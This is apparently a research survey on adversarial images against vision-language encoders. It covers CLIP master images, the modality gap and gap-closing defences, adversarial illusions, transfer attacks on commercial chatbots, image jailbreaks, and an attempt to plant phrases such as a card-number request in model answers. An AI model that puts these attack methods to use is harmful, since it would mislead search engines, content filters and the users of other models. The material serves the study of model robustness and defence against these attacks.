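Freiberger and colleagues suggest that an image built for 25 labels also matches hundreds of others because many of the labels are related in meaning. To test this, they built images to match half of the terms under "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" or "musical instrument". The other half scored only slightly lower, with a few exceptions.

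This shows that the effect spreads to close relatives, but 25 random classes are unlikely to include a close relative of nearly every other ImageNet class. The images may also match text in general. In the painting test, the caption "Random noise image" was not a target, yet the three master images scored 0.22 to 0.27 with it, including the one that still looks like a photograph, while the real paintings scored 0.12 to 0.18. This could happen if the search moves an image's embedding towards the region where text embeddings lie. Consistent with this, *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) reports that an image aligned with the centre of the text queries matched them better on average (0.392) than real images matched their own captions (0.311). Scores for the dog image against the names of vegetables would help to separate the two explanations, but Freiberger and colleagues do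 not report them.

### High scores without high confidence

A master image can have a very high cosine score and a low softmax confidence. Applying the softmax formula to the published scores for the ten titles gives these results:

| Image | Highest cosine score | Largest softmax share |
|---|---|---|
| The real "Mona Lisa" | 0.32 | Over 99.99% |
| Master image, free gradient search | 0.55 | 18% |
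| Master image, search near a photograph | 0.49 | 56% |
| Master image, evolutionary search | 0.38 | 95% |

The strongest master image has the lowest confidence. Its scores with the ten titles are nearly tied, so a classifier that rejects images below 50% confidence would reject it, even allowing for rounding in the published scores.

The other two master images have less even scores. The evolved one scores 0.38 with "Mona Lisa" and 0.32 or 0.33 with the rest, and that lead of 0.05 is enough to give "Mona Lisa" 95% confidence. So the confidence stays low only if the search makes the scores nearly equal.

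The result also depends on the list, as it did with the noise image. If the list contained only the targeted title "Mona Lisa" and the alternative "Random noise image", the strongest master image would score 0.55 for the first and 0.24 for the second, and the softmax confidence in "Mona Lisa" would be practically 100%. An attacker who wants one label on a fixed list can target that label alone, as in the 2014 experiments.

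Master images are a greater threat to search engines and threshold filters, which use the cosine score directly. A filter that accepts any image scoring above 0.3 would accept all three master images for every title. Freiberger and colleagues point out that someone could use such images to bury pictures on a censored topic or to show an advert to people searching for rival brands. Because one image could affect many search terms, this would take far fewer uploads than using ordinary adversarial images.

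### Other encoders and later tests

Freiberger and colleagues also attacked three other models, using the search near a photograph and between 25 and 100 ImageNet classes. On a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder (a ResNet) instead of a transformer, the master images scored about as high as real photographs. They scored clearly higher than real photographs on SigLIP and on BLIP, a later model trained partly by contrastive matching. The weakness is therefore not specific to transformers or to CLIP's way of training. The team built new images for each model, so these results don't show that one master image can fool several models.

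Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, tested newer encoders in document search, where a system treats each page as an image and looks for the one that answers a question. They altered a single page, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, to match every question in a set, then tested it on 20 new questions. The page ranked first for 90 to 98% of them with a large version of CLIP. It never ranked first with ColPali and GME, two newer encoders trained for document search, but it reached the top five for about 5% of questions on ColPali and 13 to 19% on GME.

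The researchers link this difference to the modality gap, which is wide in CLIP and small in the newer encoders. But CLIP was also much worse at the task to begin with, ranking a correct page first for only 21% of questions, compared with 67% for ColPali and 58% for GME, so the altered page had weaker competition. The small budget also matters, because a search free to change every pixel might still produce a master image for ColPali or GME.

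Shereen and colleagues also tried the attack without access to the target models. Neither pages built against other models nor pages that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash designed for all questions ever reached the top five. Some generated pages did well when aimed at a single question, probably because the encoders could read the text on them. At least in this setting, matching every question at once seems to require access to the encoder.

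In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) went back to building a separate image for each description. They started from a white square and changed one random colour value at a time, keeping each change only if the score rose. After 50,000 attempts, the image still looked blank except for a few hundred coloured dots. With OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, these images scored an average of 0.33 with their target captions, compared with 0.27 for real photographs. The intended caption ranked first out of 1,000 in 94.1% of cases. Images with the same number of random dots did no better than chance.

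The method needed only the model's scores, but its success depended heavily on the starting image. Starting from black instead of white cut the success rate to 35.3%, and starting from random noise cut it to 0.1%. The low rate from noise reflects a limit of this search and does not prove that noise is safe, because the gradient search of Freiberger and colleagues also started from random pixels.

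Gupta and colleagues got similar results with DINOv3, an encoder trained only on images. They used the average embedding of a class's photographs as the target, and the target ranked first in 85.8% of cases. DINOv3 has no modality gap because it has no text embeddings. Fooling images made to match one target therefore don't require a gap, though master images, which have to match many texts, could still depend on it.

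The dotted images were fragile. Cropping to the central 90% cut the success rate on OpenCLIP from 94% to 5%, and ordinary JPEG compression cut it to 14%. A website that crops or recompresses uploads would therefore stop most of them, unless the attacker allowed for this while building the images. Images built for one version of OpenCLIP also worked on another in only 1.1% of cases.

Freiberger and colleagues did not test their master images against such processing. Chen and colleagues converted theirs to greyscale, which lowered the scores by 63%, while scores for the original pictures fell by 8.5%. They also recreated the three kinds of master image from the earlier study, and converting those to greyscale sharply lowered their scores too.

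### Evidence that master images are off the manifold

The master images that look like static are clearly unlike photographs. It is harder to tell whether the altered photograph is off-manifold, and its low cosine similarity to the original (0.29) does not settle this, for the reasons given earlier.

The scores are stronger evidence. No real painting scored above 0.33 with its own title, but the altered photograph scored at least 0.45 with all ten titles. Its embedding must therefore point in a direction far from that of any painting's embedding. This argument is much weaker for the evolved image, because most of its scores are within the range of real matches.

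A second piece of evidence is that searching near a photograph gave poor results with budgets of 10/255 or less, which Freiberger and colleagues take as a sign that a master image has to leave the manifold. However, Shereen and colleagues succeeded against CLIP with a budget of 8/255. Their questions all came from one collection of documents about artificial intelligence, and the competing pages matched those questions poorly. The budget an attacker needs seems to depend on how varied the texts are and how well the real images match them. The budget also limits only the change in pixels, and a small change in pixels can move an embedding a long way.

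In the third test, Freiberger and colleagues examined where in the image the matching information is. They heavily blurred one square at a time, covering about 5% of the picture, and measured the change in score. In real paintings, the effect was moderate and depended on which part they blurred. In the master images, blurring any part lowered the scores by 0.1 to 0.2, and no region corresponded to a particular title. They conclude that master images are also sensitive to cropping, though they did not crop any.

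This shows that the score comes from a pattern spread over the whole image, not from recognisable objects as in a painting. But an image can be off the manifold without being fragile. The evolved image looks nothing like a photograph, yet it withstood blurring better than the other two.

Two further results fit the off-manifold account without proving it. A detector trained on altered photographs recognised new ones with 99% accuracy, and shifting CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other made existing master images largely ineffective. A more direct test would check whether a master image's embedding is further from its nearest neighbours in a large set of real photographs than photographs usually are from each other. Freiberger and colleagues report only the distance to the one photograph they started from.

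## Tests of the gap between image and text embeddings as a cause

Because of the modality gap, even a good photograph's embedding lies some distance from its caption's. Freiberger and colleagues suspected that the gap makes master images possible, because an unnatural image might get closer to the captions than any photograph can. Narrowing the gap disrupted their existing master images, but new ones built against the altered model still worked fairly well.

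### Two regions on one sphere

Liang and colleagues discovered the modality gap in 2022. They averaged CLIP's embeddings of photographs and, separately, its embeddings of the captions. The two averages were 0.82 apart. Models that pair text with videos, medical images or amino-acid sequences had similar gaps.

The gap accounts for roughly half of the squared distance between the embeddings of a photograph and its caption. This half is common to all pairs, and the rest varies from pair to pair. For two embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2 × (1 − cosine), so a pair with a cosine of 0.3 has a squared distance of 1.4. The offset between the centroids contributes 0.82², or about 0.67, of that.

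The gap between image and text embeddings comes partly from how training starts. An encoder with random weights sends all its inputs to nearly the same place, which Liang and colleagues call the cone effect. In one untrained network, the embeddings of pairs of photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. The place depends on the random weights, so two separately initialized encoders almost always start apart.

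However, the starting point cannot fully explain the gap. They also trained a CLIP model after rotating its text embeddings onto its image embeddings, which cut the initial gap to 0.04, but the gap grew to 0.75 by the end of training. In a model with an ordinary start, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30.

### How a gap can survive training

The contrastive loss, the quantity that training minimises, is lowest when every image coincides with its caption. But it is almost as low whenever each image is clearly closer to its own caption than to the others, even if a gap remains. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, derive why training tends to end in such a state:

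1. **Two tight clusters.** Images and texts start in separate clusters. In 50 random initialisations of CLIP, the distances within each cluster were much smaller than the distance between the two.
2. **Flattening.** Training pulls each text towards its own image and pushes it away from the others. Each image divides one unit of probability among all the texts. A text on the near side of its cluster collects more than one unit in total, so the push is stronger and it moves back. A text on the far side collects less and moves forward. The cluster therefore becomes flat in the direction of the gap, and the same happens to the images.
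3. **Alignment in the other directions.** Once every text collects about one unit, the pull and the push along the gap cancel. Training continues to line up images and captions in all the other directions, but no longer moves the clusters together.

The force on text i along the gap is proportional to 1 − S_i, where S_i is the total probability it collects. Near the start of training,

S_i ≈ 1 + (2/τ) · (μ_image − μ_text) · (y_i − μ_text)

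Here y_i is the text's embedding, the μ's are the centroids, and τ is the softmax temperature. S_i is above 1 for texts closer to the images than the average text is.

At the end, each image's embedding differs from its caption's embedding by the same vector. That vector is at right angles to the differences between image embeddings and to the differences between text embeddings. Chowers and colleagues found that this property nearly holds in several real models.

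The last step of the proof is weak because it assumes that every text continues to receive exactly one unit. This was approximately true late in their simulations, but those simulations moved points directly instead of training encoders. In the simulations, a gap that started at zero also stayed at zero, whereas Liang and colleagues saw one grow from almost nothing in a real model. The derivation therefore explains how an initial gap survives, but not how training can create one.

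### Rival explanations

Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, attribute the gap to dimensional collapse, where embeddings vary along only some of the available directions. In an untrained CLIP with 512 dimensions, 25 directions captured 99% of the variation among images, and 230 did so for captions. That leaves at least 257 directions in which both sets are nearly constant, but at different values. Training does not move the embeddings along those directions, so the difference remains.

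Chowers and colleagues object that collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for the gap. In one of their simulations, a gap survived even though both clusters varied equally in every direction. In another, the gap closed although each cluster varied along a single line.

Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, attribute the gap to an information imbalance between images and captions. A caption mentions only a few of the things in a picture, and the image encoder cannot predict which ones. Its embedding therefore can't match the caption's exactly, so training can reduce the loss further only by pushing mismatched pairs apart, which separates images from texts. They trained CLIP models on about 9 million web images with full, half and quarter captions, and found that the gap shrank as they kept more of each caption.

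They also trained two image encoders that began with identical weights. The final gap was 0.058 when both encoders always received the same image, and 0.265 when one of them received a random crop half the time. Chowers and colleagues reply with a proof that if two images share one caption, the loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide. But their example has no other caption to push the images away from, so the proof is weak evidence about a realistic batch.

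A third group of explanations attributes the gap to the loss. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) proposes the name "contrastive gap" because a gap remained in an experiment designed to remove the other suggested causes. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), Mager, Nassar and Hansen trained two identically initialised encoders on handwritten digits. The centroids were 0.75 apart with CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, but about 0.07 apart at temperatures of 0.09 and above.

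A caption that wrongly scores 0.05 higher than the correct one illustrates their analysis. At a temperature of 0.01, this error adds about 5 to the loss. If the model can't correct the ranking, it can still move all the scores closer together until the difference is 0.01, and the error then adds only about 1. Scores that close together mean that the captions form a tight cluster some distance from the image.

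These explanations are more compatible than they look. Mager and colleagues gave their two encoders differently rotated, cropped and noisy versions of each digit, so the pairs were imperfect, as in Schrodi and colleagues' cropping experiment. A gap seems to form when the temperature is low and the encoders cannot match the pairs exactly, and separate starting points make it larger. The evidence is still limited. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) points out that most of the explanations rest on numerical examples with few pairs.

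### From a gap to a master image

Freiberger and colleagues reason that the limit of about 0.3 applies to embeddings of natural images. If so, a search that can leave the image manifold might find an embedding that matches every caption on a list better than the real pictures do. Chen and colleagues also name the gap as the likely weakness. They show that raising an image's average score moves its embedding towards the average of the target texts.

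The hypothesis also needs the texts to be close to each other, or no single image could match them all. The highest average cosine that any embedding can have with n texts is

√( [1 + (n − 1) · c] / n )

where c is the average cosine between two of the texts. Liang and colleagues measured about 0.51 for captions. At that value the ceiling is 0.75 for ten texts and 0.73 for 25. If the texts were at right angles to each other, it would be 0.32 and 0.20, and a master image would have little or no advantage over a photograph that scores 0.3.

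Two things therefore help a master image outscore photographs. The text embeddings are close together, so one image embedding can score highly with all of them, and the gap between image and text embeddings keeps the photographs' scores low.

### Moving the embeddings together

To test the hypothesis, Freiberger and colleagues computed the centroids of CLIP's embeddings for ImageNet photographs and labels. They moved every image embedding a quarter of the way along the gap towards the texts, and every text embedding the same distance towards the images. These shifts halved the gap, as measured before CLIP rescales the embeddings to length 1. They chose a quarter because that kept CLIP's accuracy closest to the original.

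They measured how many photographs from the 25 targeted classes each master image outscored. They also built new master images against the shifted model.

| Search method | Existing image, original model | Existing image, shifted model | New image, shifted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free gradient search | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Gradient search near a photograph | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |
| Evolutionary search | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |

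The last column, which shows an adaptive attack, matters most for judging a defence. A new image would typically rank in the middle of the search results instead of at the top. This is an improvement, but the test used only one image per method, and a longer or better attack might do more damage.

The new images outscored even more of the photographs on the original model (77%, 53% and 49%). The shift therefore helps real photographs relative to fooling images, even when the attacker has optimised the images for the shift.

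### What the shift does to a score

Some algebra suggests why. Let x be an image embedding, y a text embedding, and D the image centroid minus the text centroid. If both embeddings move by a fraction λ of D, their product becomes

(x − λD) · (y + λD) = x·y + λ x·D − λ y·D − λ²|D|²

A search compares many images with one text. The last two terms are the same for every image, so only λ x·D can change the images' ranking. For photographs this term is nearly constant, because the gap is almost at right angles to the differences between their embeddings. An image whose embedding has moved towards the text embeddings has a smaller x·D, so the shift raises its score less or even lowers it.

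This interpretation is an inference from the formula. Freiberger and colleagues do not report it, and it is exact only before the embeddings are rescaled. An invented example, covering both before and after rescaling, uses the gap of 0.82 and assumes that the two centroids are equally long and that the text has an average position along the gap.

| | Photograph | Master image |
|---|---|---|
| Original score, x·y | 0.30 | 0.45 |
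| Position along the gap, x·D | 0.34 | −0.15 |
| After the shift, before rescaling | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| After rescaling to length 1 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The shift removes most of the master image's lead over the photograph, and rescaling then puts it behind the photograph. The shift shortens the photograph's embedding and lengthens the master image's, so dividing by these lengths raises the photograph's score but barely changes the master image's.

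In effect, the shift penalises images that lie too far towards the text side. It would therefore counter existing master images even if the gap did not cause them. The results are clearer evidence of where those images lie in embedding space than of what caused the weakness.

A shift of the same size in a random direction would be a useful control. If it disrupted existing master images just as much, they might simply be fragile, as their sensitivity to blurring suggests. The tested shift closed only half the gap, so the remaining half might explain why the new images succeed.

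### Robustness to random noise

Chowers and colleagues offer a different argument for closing the gap. They define robustness as the probability that an item's nearest match stays the same when random noise disturbs the embeddings it is compared with.

Consider an image and two captions, A and B, with A slightly closer. Let v be the vector from the midpoint between the captions to the image, and w the difference between the caption embeddings. A's lead is w·v. Random noise with variance σ² in every direction, added to the captions, changes that lead by an amount whose variance is

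2σ² · |v|²

Moving the image towards the captions along the gap shortens v but does not change the lead, because the gap is at right angles to w. With less noise and the same lead, the label is less likely to change. For example, if the lead and σ are both 0.05 and the noise is normally distributed, shortening v from 1 to 0.6 raises the chance of keeping label A from 76% to 88%.

They also proved that moving all the captions in a direction perpendicular to the differences between them leaves every image's nearest caption unchanged, so closing the gap this way does not reduce accuracy. Real gaps are not exactly perpendicular to these differences, so their algorithm first removes the part of the gap vector that lies along the captions' variation.

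Chowers and colleagues tested three kinds of disturbance:

- **Gaussian noise.** They added random noise to the text embeddings of several models, 100 times for each setting. Robustness rose steadily as they closed the gap and fell when they widened it, while accuracy without noise stayed the same.
- **Quantisation.** They rounded the numbers in each embedding to a limited set of values, which saves storage. A smaller gap again meant that fewer answers changed.
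- **Rephrasing.** They replaced the answer options in multiple-choice questions about pictures. Accuracy on the altered questions rose as the gap closed. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because changing the wording shifts many embeddings in a similar way. The wrong options were also replaced by unrelated answers, so the test involved more than rewording.

None of these disturbances is an adversarial image. The proof that accuracy doesn't change holds for any image embedding, including that of a perturbed photograph, so this method cannot protect a zero-shot classifier from an adversarial image. If an attack makes CLIP choose the wrong label, moving the captions in exactly this way leaves that label ranked first.

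This is consistent with the master-image experiment. An image search compares images with each other, so the guarantee would apply only if the shift were at right angles to the differences between all the images. This is nearly true of photographs but not of a master image that lies towards the text side, so the master image's rank can fall while the order of the photographs barely changes. Both studies' results favour a smaller gap, but one study concerns random changes to embeddings and the other concerns images built to rank first in a search.

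*Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) comes closer to testing whether the gap makes CLIP vulnerable to attacks on photographs. Its method, COLA, projects embeddings into a space defined by the texts and then matches local features of the image and the text, without retraining CLIP. The paper reports better accuracy under attack across 14 benchmarks, with accuracy on unaltered images preserved. But COLA changes more than the distance between the average image and text embeddings, so the improvement can't be attributed to a smaller gap alone.

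### Reasons to keep the gap

Several studies found that the gap does little harm in ordinary use and sometimes helps. Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's embeddings by different amounts to widen or narrow the gap, and measured accuracy on five tasks. Accuracy was highest with a larger gap on three tasks and with a smaller gap on the other two. The biggest improvement was on satellite images, where a smaller gap raised accuracy from 54.1% to 56.5%.

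A larger gap also reduced one kind of social bias. Liang and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of faces and a list of labels that included animals and words such as "criminal". Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced the share of offensive labels for all seven groups tested, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 models and found that those with larger gaps performed slightly better, if anything. Larger models and datasets probably explain this. Among models trained on the same data, a smaller gap correlated with better performance in seven of ten comparisons, though most of these correlations were not statistically significant. Removing the few embedding dimensions that contribute most to the gap made performance worse.

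They also suggest that the gap helps the model adjust its certainty. CLIP's temperature changes the certainty of all predictions at once, whereas changing the distance between images and texts can adjust it for individual images. To test this, they continued training a model on captions cut to a quarter of their length. The gap grew more when they fixed the temperature than when they let it change, and the model became about as uncertain in both cases. Closing the gap might therefore make a model's confidence less reliable on ordinary photographs, even if it helps against master images.

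The method of closing the gap also matters. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on captioned photographs in three ways. Their new loss, xNCE, also compares some images with other images and some texts with other texts, so separating image embeddings from text embeddings no longer reduces the loss as easily.

| Training method | Final gap | Correct caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
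| Standard loss, low temperature | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Standard loss, high temperature | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| xNCE with 1% mixing | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |

Raising the temperature closes the gap between image and text embeddings but makes the model unfit for many uses. The new loss function closes most of the gap with almost no drop in performance. These experiments measure ordinary performance, so they don't show whether either model resists fooling images.

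### An experiment that would decide

The most direct test would be to train two models on the same data, from the same starting weights, one with the standard loss and one with a loss such as xNCE. Researchers would then build new master images against each model, with full access to its weights and equal computation, and compare them with the same photographs. This would change the gap during training rather than by shifting the embeddings afterwards.

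If the gap is the main cause, master images should outscore far fewer photographs on the model with the small gap than on the one with the large gap. Matching images and texts are closer together in the models that Mager and colleagues trained, where their measure of the average distance fell from 1.38 to 0.83. This leaves less room for an unnatural image to outscore a real one. If master images worked equally well on both models, the gap could not be essential.

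A positive result would need a further check, because comparing texts with each other during training may also spread their embeddings out, which would lower the ceiling for a master image even if the gap stayed the same. Researchers could separate the two effects by measuring the average cosine between text embeddings and including a model whose text embeddings are spread out but whose gap remains large.

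## Experiments with small changes to ordinary photographs

A master image usually requires a visible change because it has to match many texts at once. A much smaller change can make a photograph match one unrelated text. If the attacker knows the encoder's weights, changing each colour value by 1 on the 0–255 scale is often enough, and people see no difference.

### How a tiny change moves an embedding

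Each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224-by-224 image has a small influence on the image's cosine score with a given text. An attacker with the weights can move every value in the direction that raises the score. For small changes, the total effect is roughly

change in score ≈ ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

Here ε is the perturbation budget and g_k is how fast the score changes with colour value k. No term is negative, so the contributions don't cancel. Suppose the image has 150,528 colour values and each g_k is 0.001 in size. A budget of 1/255 then raises the score by 150,528 × 0.001 / 255, or about 0.59. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically shift the score by only 0.0015. This is why a chosen pattern is harmful at a strength where ordinary camera noise is harmless.

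The error then affects every system that uses the encoder. A zero-shot classifier or a search engine receives only the embedding, so it cannot detect that the pixels still show a dog. Generative models usually receive many vectors per image instead of one, but these come from the same kind of encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) found that attacking the image encoder alone is enough to mislead several complete models.

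### The collapse of plain CLIP

In *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* (2021), Stanislav Fort showed that small changes to an image easily switched the label CLIP gave it. The altered images also matched descriptions related to the new label. CLIP labelled one altered photo of an aeroplane "frog", and when Fort replaced the labels with synonyms, it labelled the same photo "toad". Another aeroplane photo, altered to match "deer", also matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", though such vague descriptions matched much less often.

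Fort concludes that CLIP matches the altered image to the broad concept, and that the effect is not just a quirk of one label. This is consistent with the geometry of the embeddings. If "frog" and "toad" have similar embeddings, an image embedding that moves close to one will also be close to the other. Fort gives examples but no success rates.

Fu (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, reports attack success rates against an undefended CLIP ViT-B/32. The attack used ten steps of projected gradient descent, with full access to the model's weights and a perturbation budget of 1/255. Any wrong label counted as a success.

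| Test set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 87.4% | 1.0% |
| General objects (Caltech101) | 85.7% | 14.7% |
| Food | 83.9% | 0.7% |
| Scenes | 58.5% | 1.1% |
| Car models | 52.0% | 0.0% |
| Satellite images | 42.6% | 0.0% |

Across all nine test sets in the survey, average accuracy falls from 59.6% to 2.4%. The satellite set has only ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. A ten-step attack is fairly weak, and a stronger one could only lower these figures.

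### Adversarial illusions

An attacker who wants a particular wrong label has a harder task. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) use the term "adversarial illusion" for an input that looks or sounds unchanged to people but whose embedding is close to a target the attacker chose. They tested ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which place images, texts and sounds in one embedding space. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they picked another label at random and altered the photograph to bring its embedding close to that label's.

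| Image and label | ImageBind: label ranked first | ImageBind: cosine score | AudioCLIP: label ranked first | AudioCLIP: cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct label | 67% | 0.29 | 27% | 0.14 |
| Unaltered, attacker's label | 0% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.07 |
| Altered by up to 1/255, attacker's label | 93% | 0.57 | 90% | 0.36 |
| Altered by up to 4/255, attacker's label | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 |
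| Altered by up to 16/255, attacker's label | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 |

Even at the smallest budget, the attacker's label came first more often than the correct label did for unaltered photographs.

Zhang and colleagues built the illusions without tailoring them to any later use of the embeddings, then passed them to other systems, including an image generator that draws a picture from an ImageBind embedding. A separate classifier recognised the attacker's target in 64% of the pictures generated from illusions, and the original subject in none. The same classifier recognised the original subject in 77% of the altered photographs themselves, compared with 85% before the change. Most of the altered photographs were therefore still recognisable to a network with different weights, and the error lay in ImageBind's embedding.

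In another test, the team aligned thermal images of street scenes with the text "A criminal with a gun" and had a language model describe the images from their embeddings. About two thirds of the descriptions mentioned something unsafe, according to GPT-4o (the paper gives both 64% and 68%). None of the descriptions of the original images did.

Illusions also transferred to encoders that the attacker had not used, but only between closely related ones. Illusions built on a transformer version of OpenCLIP always succeeded on ImageBind, whose image encoder is derived from a transformer version of CLIP. Between transformer and convolutional encoders, the success rate was 0 or 1%. Illusions built against both types at once succeeded 100% of the time on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP. The AudioCLIP figure is for a partly trained version that is still close to CLIP, and illusions did not transfer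 to the final version.

Amazon's Titan is a commercial encoder whose weights are secret. Only 3% of illusions built on open encoders worked on Titan without further changes. Using Titan's own outputs to search for illusions worked for 30% of images, and starting that search from the open-encoder illusions raised success to 42%. The samples had at most 100 images, so chance could explain part of that increase. Each image took roughly 20,000 queries, which cost just over a dollar in total.

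The Titan illusions were also weaker than the white-box ones. Their average score with the target was about 0.4, slightly below the 0.47 of real pairs, because the search stopped once the label changed. An image that changes a classifier's label can still fail in other tasks. On ImageBind, for example, illusions from the same kind of search changed the label in 98% of cases, but none made the image generator produce the target until the researchers allowed many more queries.

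### Transfer to commercial chatbots

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the weights of their main models, so most attacks on them rely on transfer from open encoders. In the usual test, researchers alter one photograph so that open encoders confuse it with a second, unrelated photograph. The commercial model then describes both, and GPT-4o rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. An attack counts as successful at a rating of about 0.5, where the descriptions share a main subject but may differ in detail.

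Three studies from 2026 report the following success rates:

| Study | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (May) | GPT-5.4: 44.5% | Claude Opus 4.6: 76.8% | Gemini 3 Flash: 50.8% |
| Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (tests in August) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61.4% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |
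| Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All* (September) | GPT-5.4: 77.2% | Claude 4.6: 81.6% | Gemini 3.1: 80.9% |

The first two studies used 1,000 pairs of photographs per model and a budget of 16/255. Jia and colleagues also tested two other versions of GPT-5.6, Luna (55.7%) and Terra (59.6%).

The rise in attack success on GPT-5.4 from 44.5% to 77.2% seems to come from better attacks rather than easier tests, because all three teams also ran an older method, M-Attack, on GPT-5.4 and got similar results (23.4%, 21.9% and 29.1%). The 2025 paper that introduced M-Attack reported over 90% success against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Unless the papers counted success differently, newer models resist M-Attack better, but newer attacks have made up much of the difference.

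Upgrading to a newer model has not reliably protected against these attacks. The attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded in 69.2% of cases on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. With the method of Jia and colleagues, success was somewhat lower on Claude Opus 5 than on Opus 4.8 (82.2%), but slightly higher on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash (77.6%). In tests by Yuan and colleagues, letting a model reason before answering changed their attack's success rates by less than three percentage points, presumably because the reasoning starts from the encoder's incorrect representation of the image.

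An attacker may not need a new pattern for each photograph. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) built one pattern per target and added it to photographs not used to build it. The attack succeeded in 61.7% of cases on GPT-4o and 56.7% on Gemini 2.0.

Most of these tests send images through programming interfaces. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) also shows examples from the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three described an altered pizza in terms of elephants. For an altered bird, the answers only shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features.

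### What the transfer rates depend on

The success rates depend heavily on how close a match the researchers require. Yuan and colleagues report results for four thresholds:

| Minimum similarity | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| 0.7 | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

These attacks often replace the main subject but rarely reproduce the whole target scene. The strictest row may understate their success, because two accurate descriptions of the same photograph may also fall short of 0.9.

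The judge seems to rarely count unrelated descriptions as matches, since four older attacks scored only 0 or 1% on every closed model at the usual threshold. But the same four attacks scored 9 to 16% on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, so something other than the attack probably accounts for part of any score on that model.

Success depends just as much on how large a change is allowed. Averaged over the three closed models, it was 4% at 4/255, 28% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255. With full access to the model, Zhang and colleagues got a chosen label in at least 90% of cases at 1/255. Changes of 16/255 can show up as faint texture in smooth areas such as sky, so the changes used against closed models are more likely to be noticed than those made with full access. The attack on closed models also needs several open encoders. When Yuan and colleagues used one instead of three, success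 fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude and 14% on Gemini.

### Images that fail to transfer

Other studies found almost no transfer. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, start from two 2024 studies of image jailbreaks, which are images built to make a model comply with harmful requests. The images worked on the models they were built for but not on other vision-language models.

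Gupta and colleagues explain this by where an attack acts. Two models can compute the same function and still represent information differently inside. A change to the input then affects both equally, but a change to one model's internal representation may mean nothing in the other's. They work out a case in which the second model's representation is a random rotation of the first's, with H dimensions. The effect on the second model, as a fraction of the effect on the first, averages zero, and its typical size is about

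√( 2 / (πH) )

For H = 768 this is about 3%, and it is as likely to help the second model as to harm it. In many generative models, a small adapter converts the encoder's output into vectors that go straight into the language model. An image therefore resembles a change to the language model's internal state, while text is its real input. Consistent with this, text jailbreaks transferred among 16 such models, with 100% success in some cases, while image jailbreaks transferred only where the models' representations were similar.

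A random rotation is an extreme case, since models trained on similar data are likely to have more in common. This similarity may explain why the attacks on commercial models succeed. These attacks are designed to change what the image appears to show, which separately trained encoders probably represent in related ways. A jailbreak has to steer the language model towards particular words, which depends more on the details of one model. This explanation is an inference from the two sets of results, and no experiment here tests both goals with the same method.

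Attacks other than jailbreaks on 2024 models can also fail to transfer. *Answer It or Not?* (2026) reports average success rates above 92% on BLIP-2 and LLaVA when the attacker knew their weights. Standard techniques for improving transfer helped little when images made using BLIP-2 were shown to three other open models.

### Changing an answer and choosing an answer

An attack can also spoil a model's answer without producing the one the attacker wanted. Liu and Lao (2026) measured these two outcomes separately in *VisInject*. They altered seven pictures within a budget of 16/255, trying to plant seven phrases, including a web address and a request for a card number, in the answers of four small open models. They then compared 6,615 answers with the answers to the same questions about the unaltered pictures.

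| Model | Wording clearly different | Substantial change, according to an AI judge | Any trace of the planted phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100% | 79.2% | 0.91% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% | 56.2% | 0.95% |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.57% |
| BLIP-2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All answers | 66.4% | 46.6% | 0.76% |

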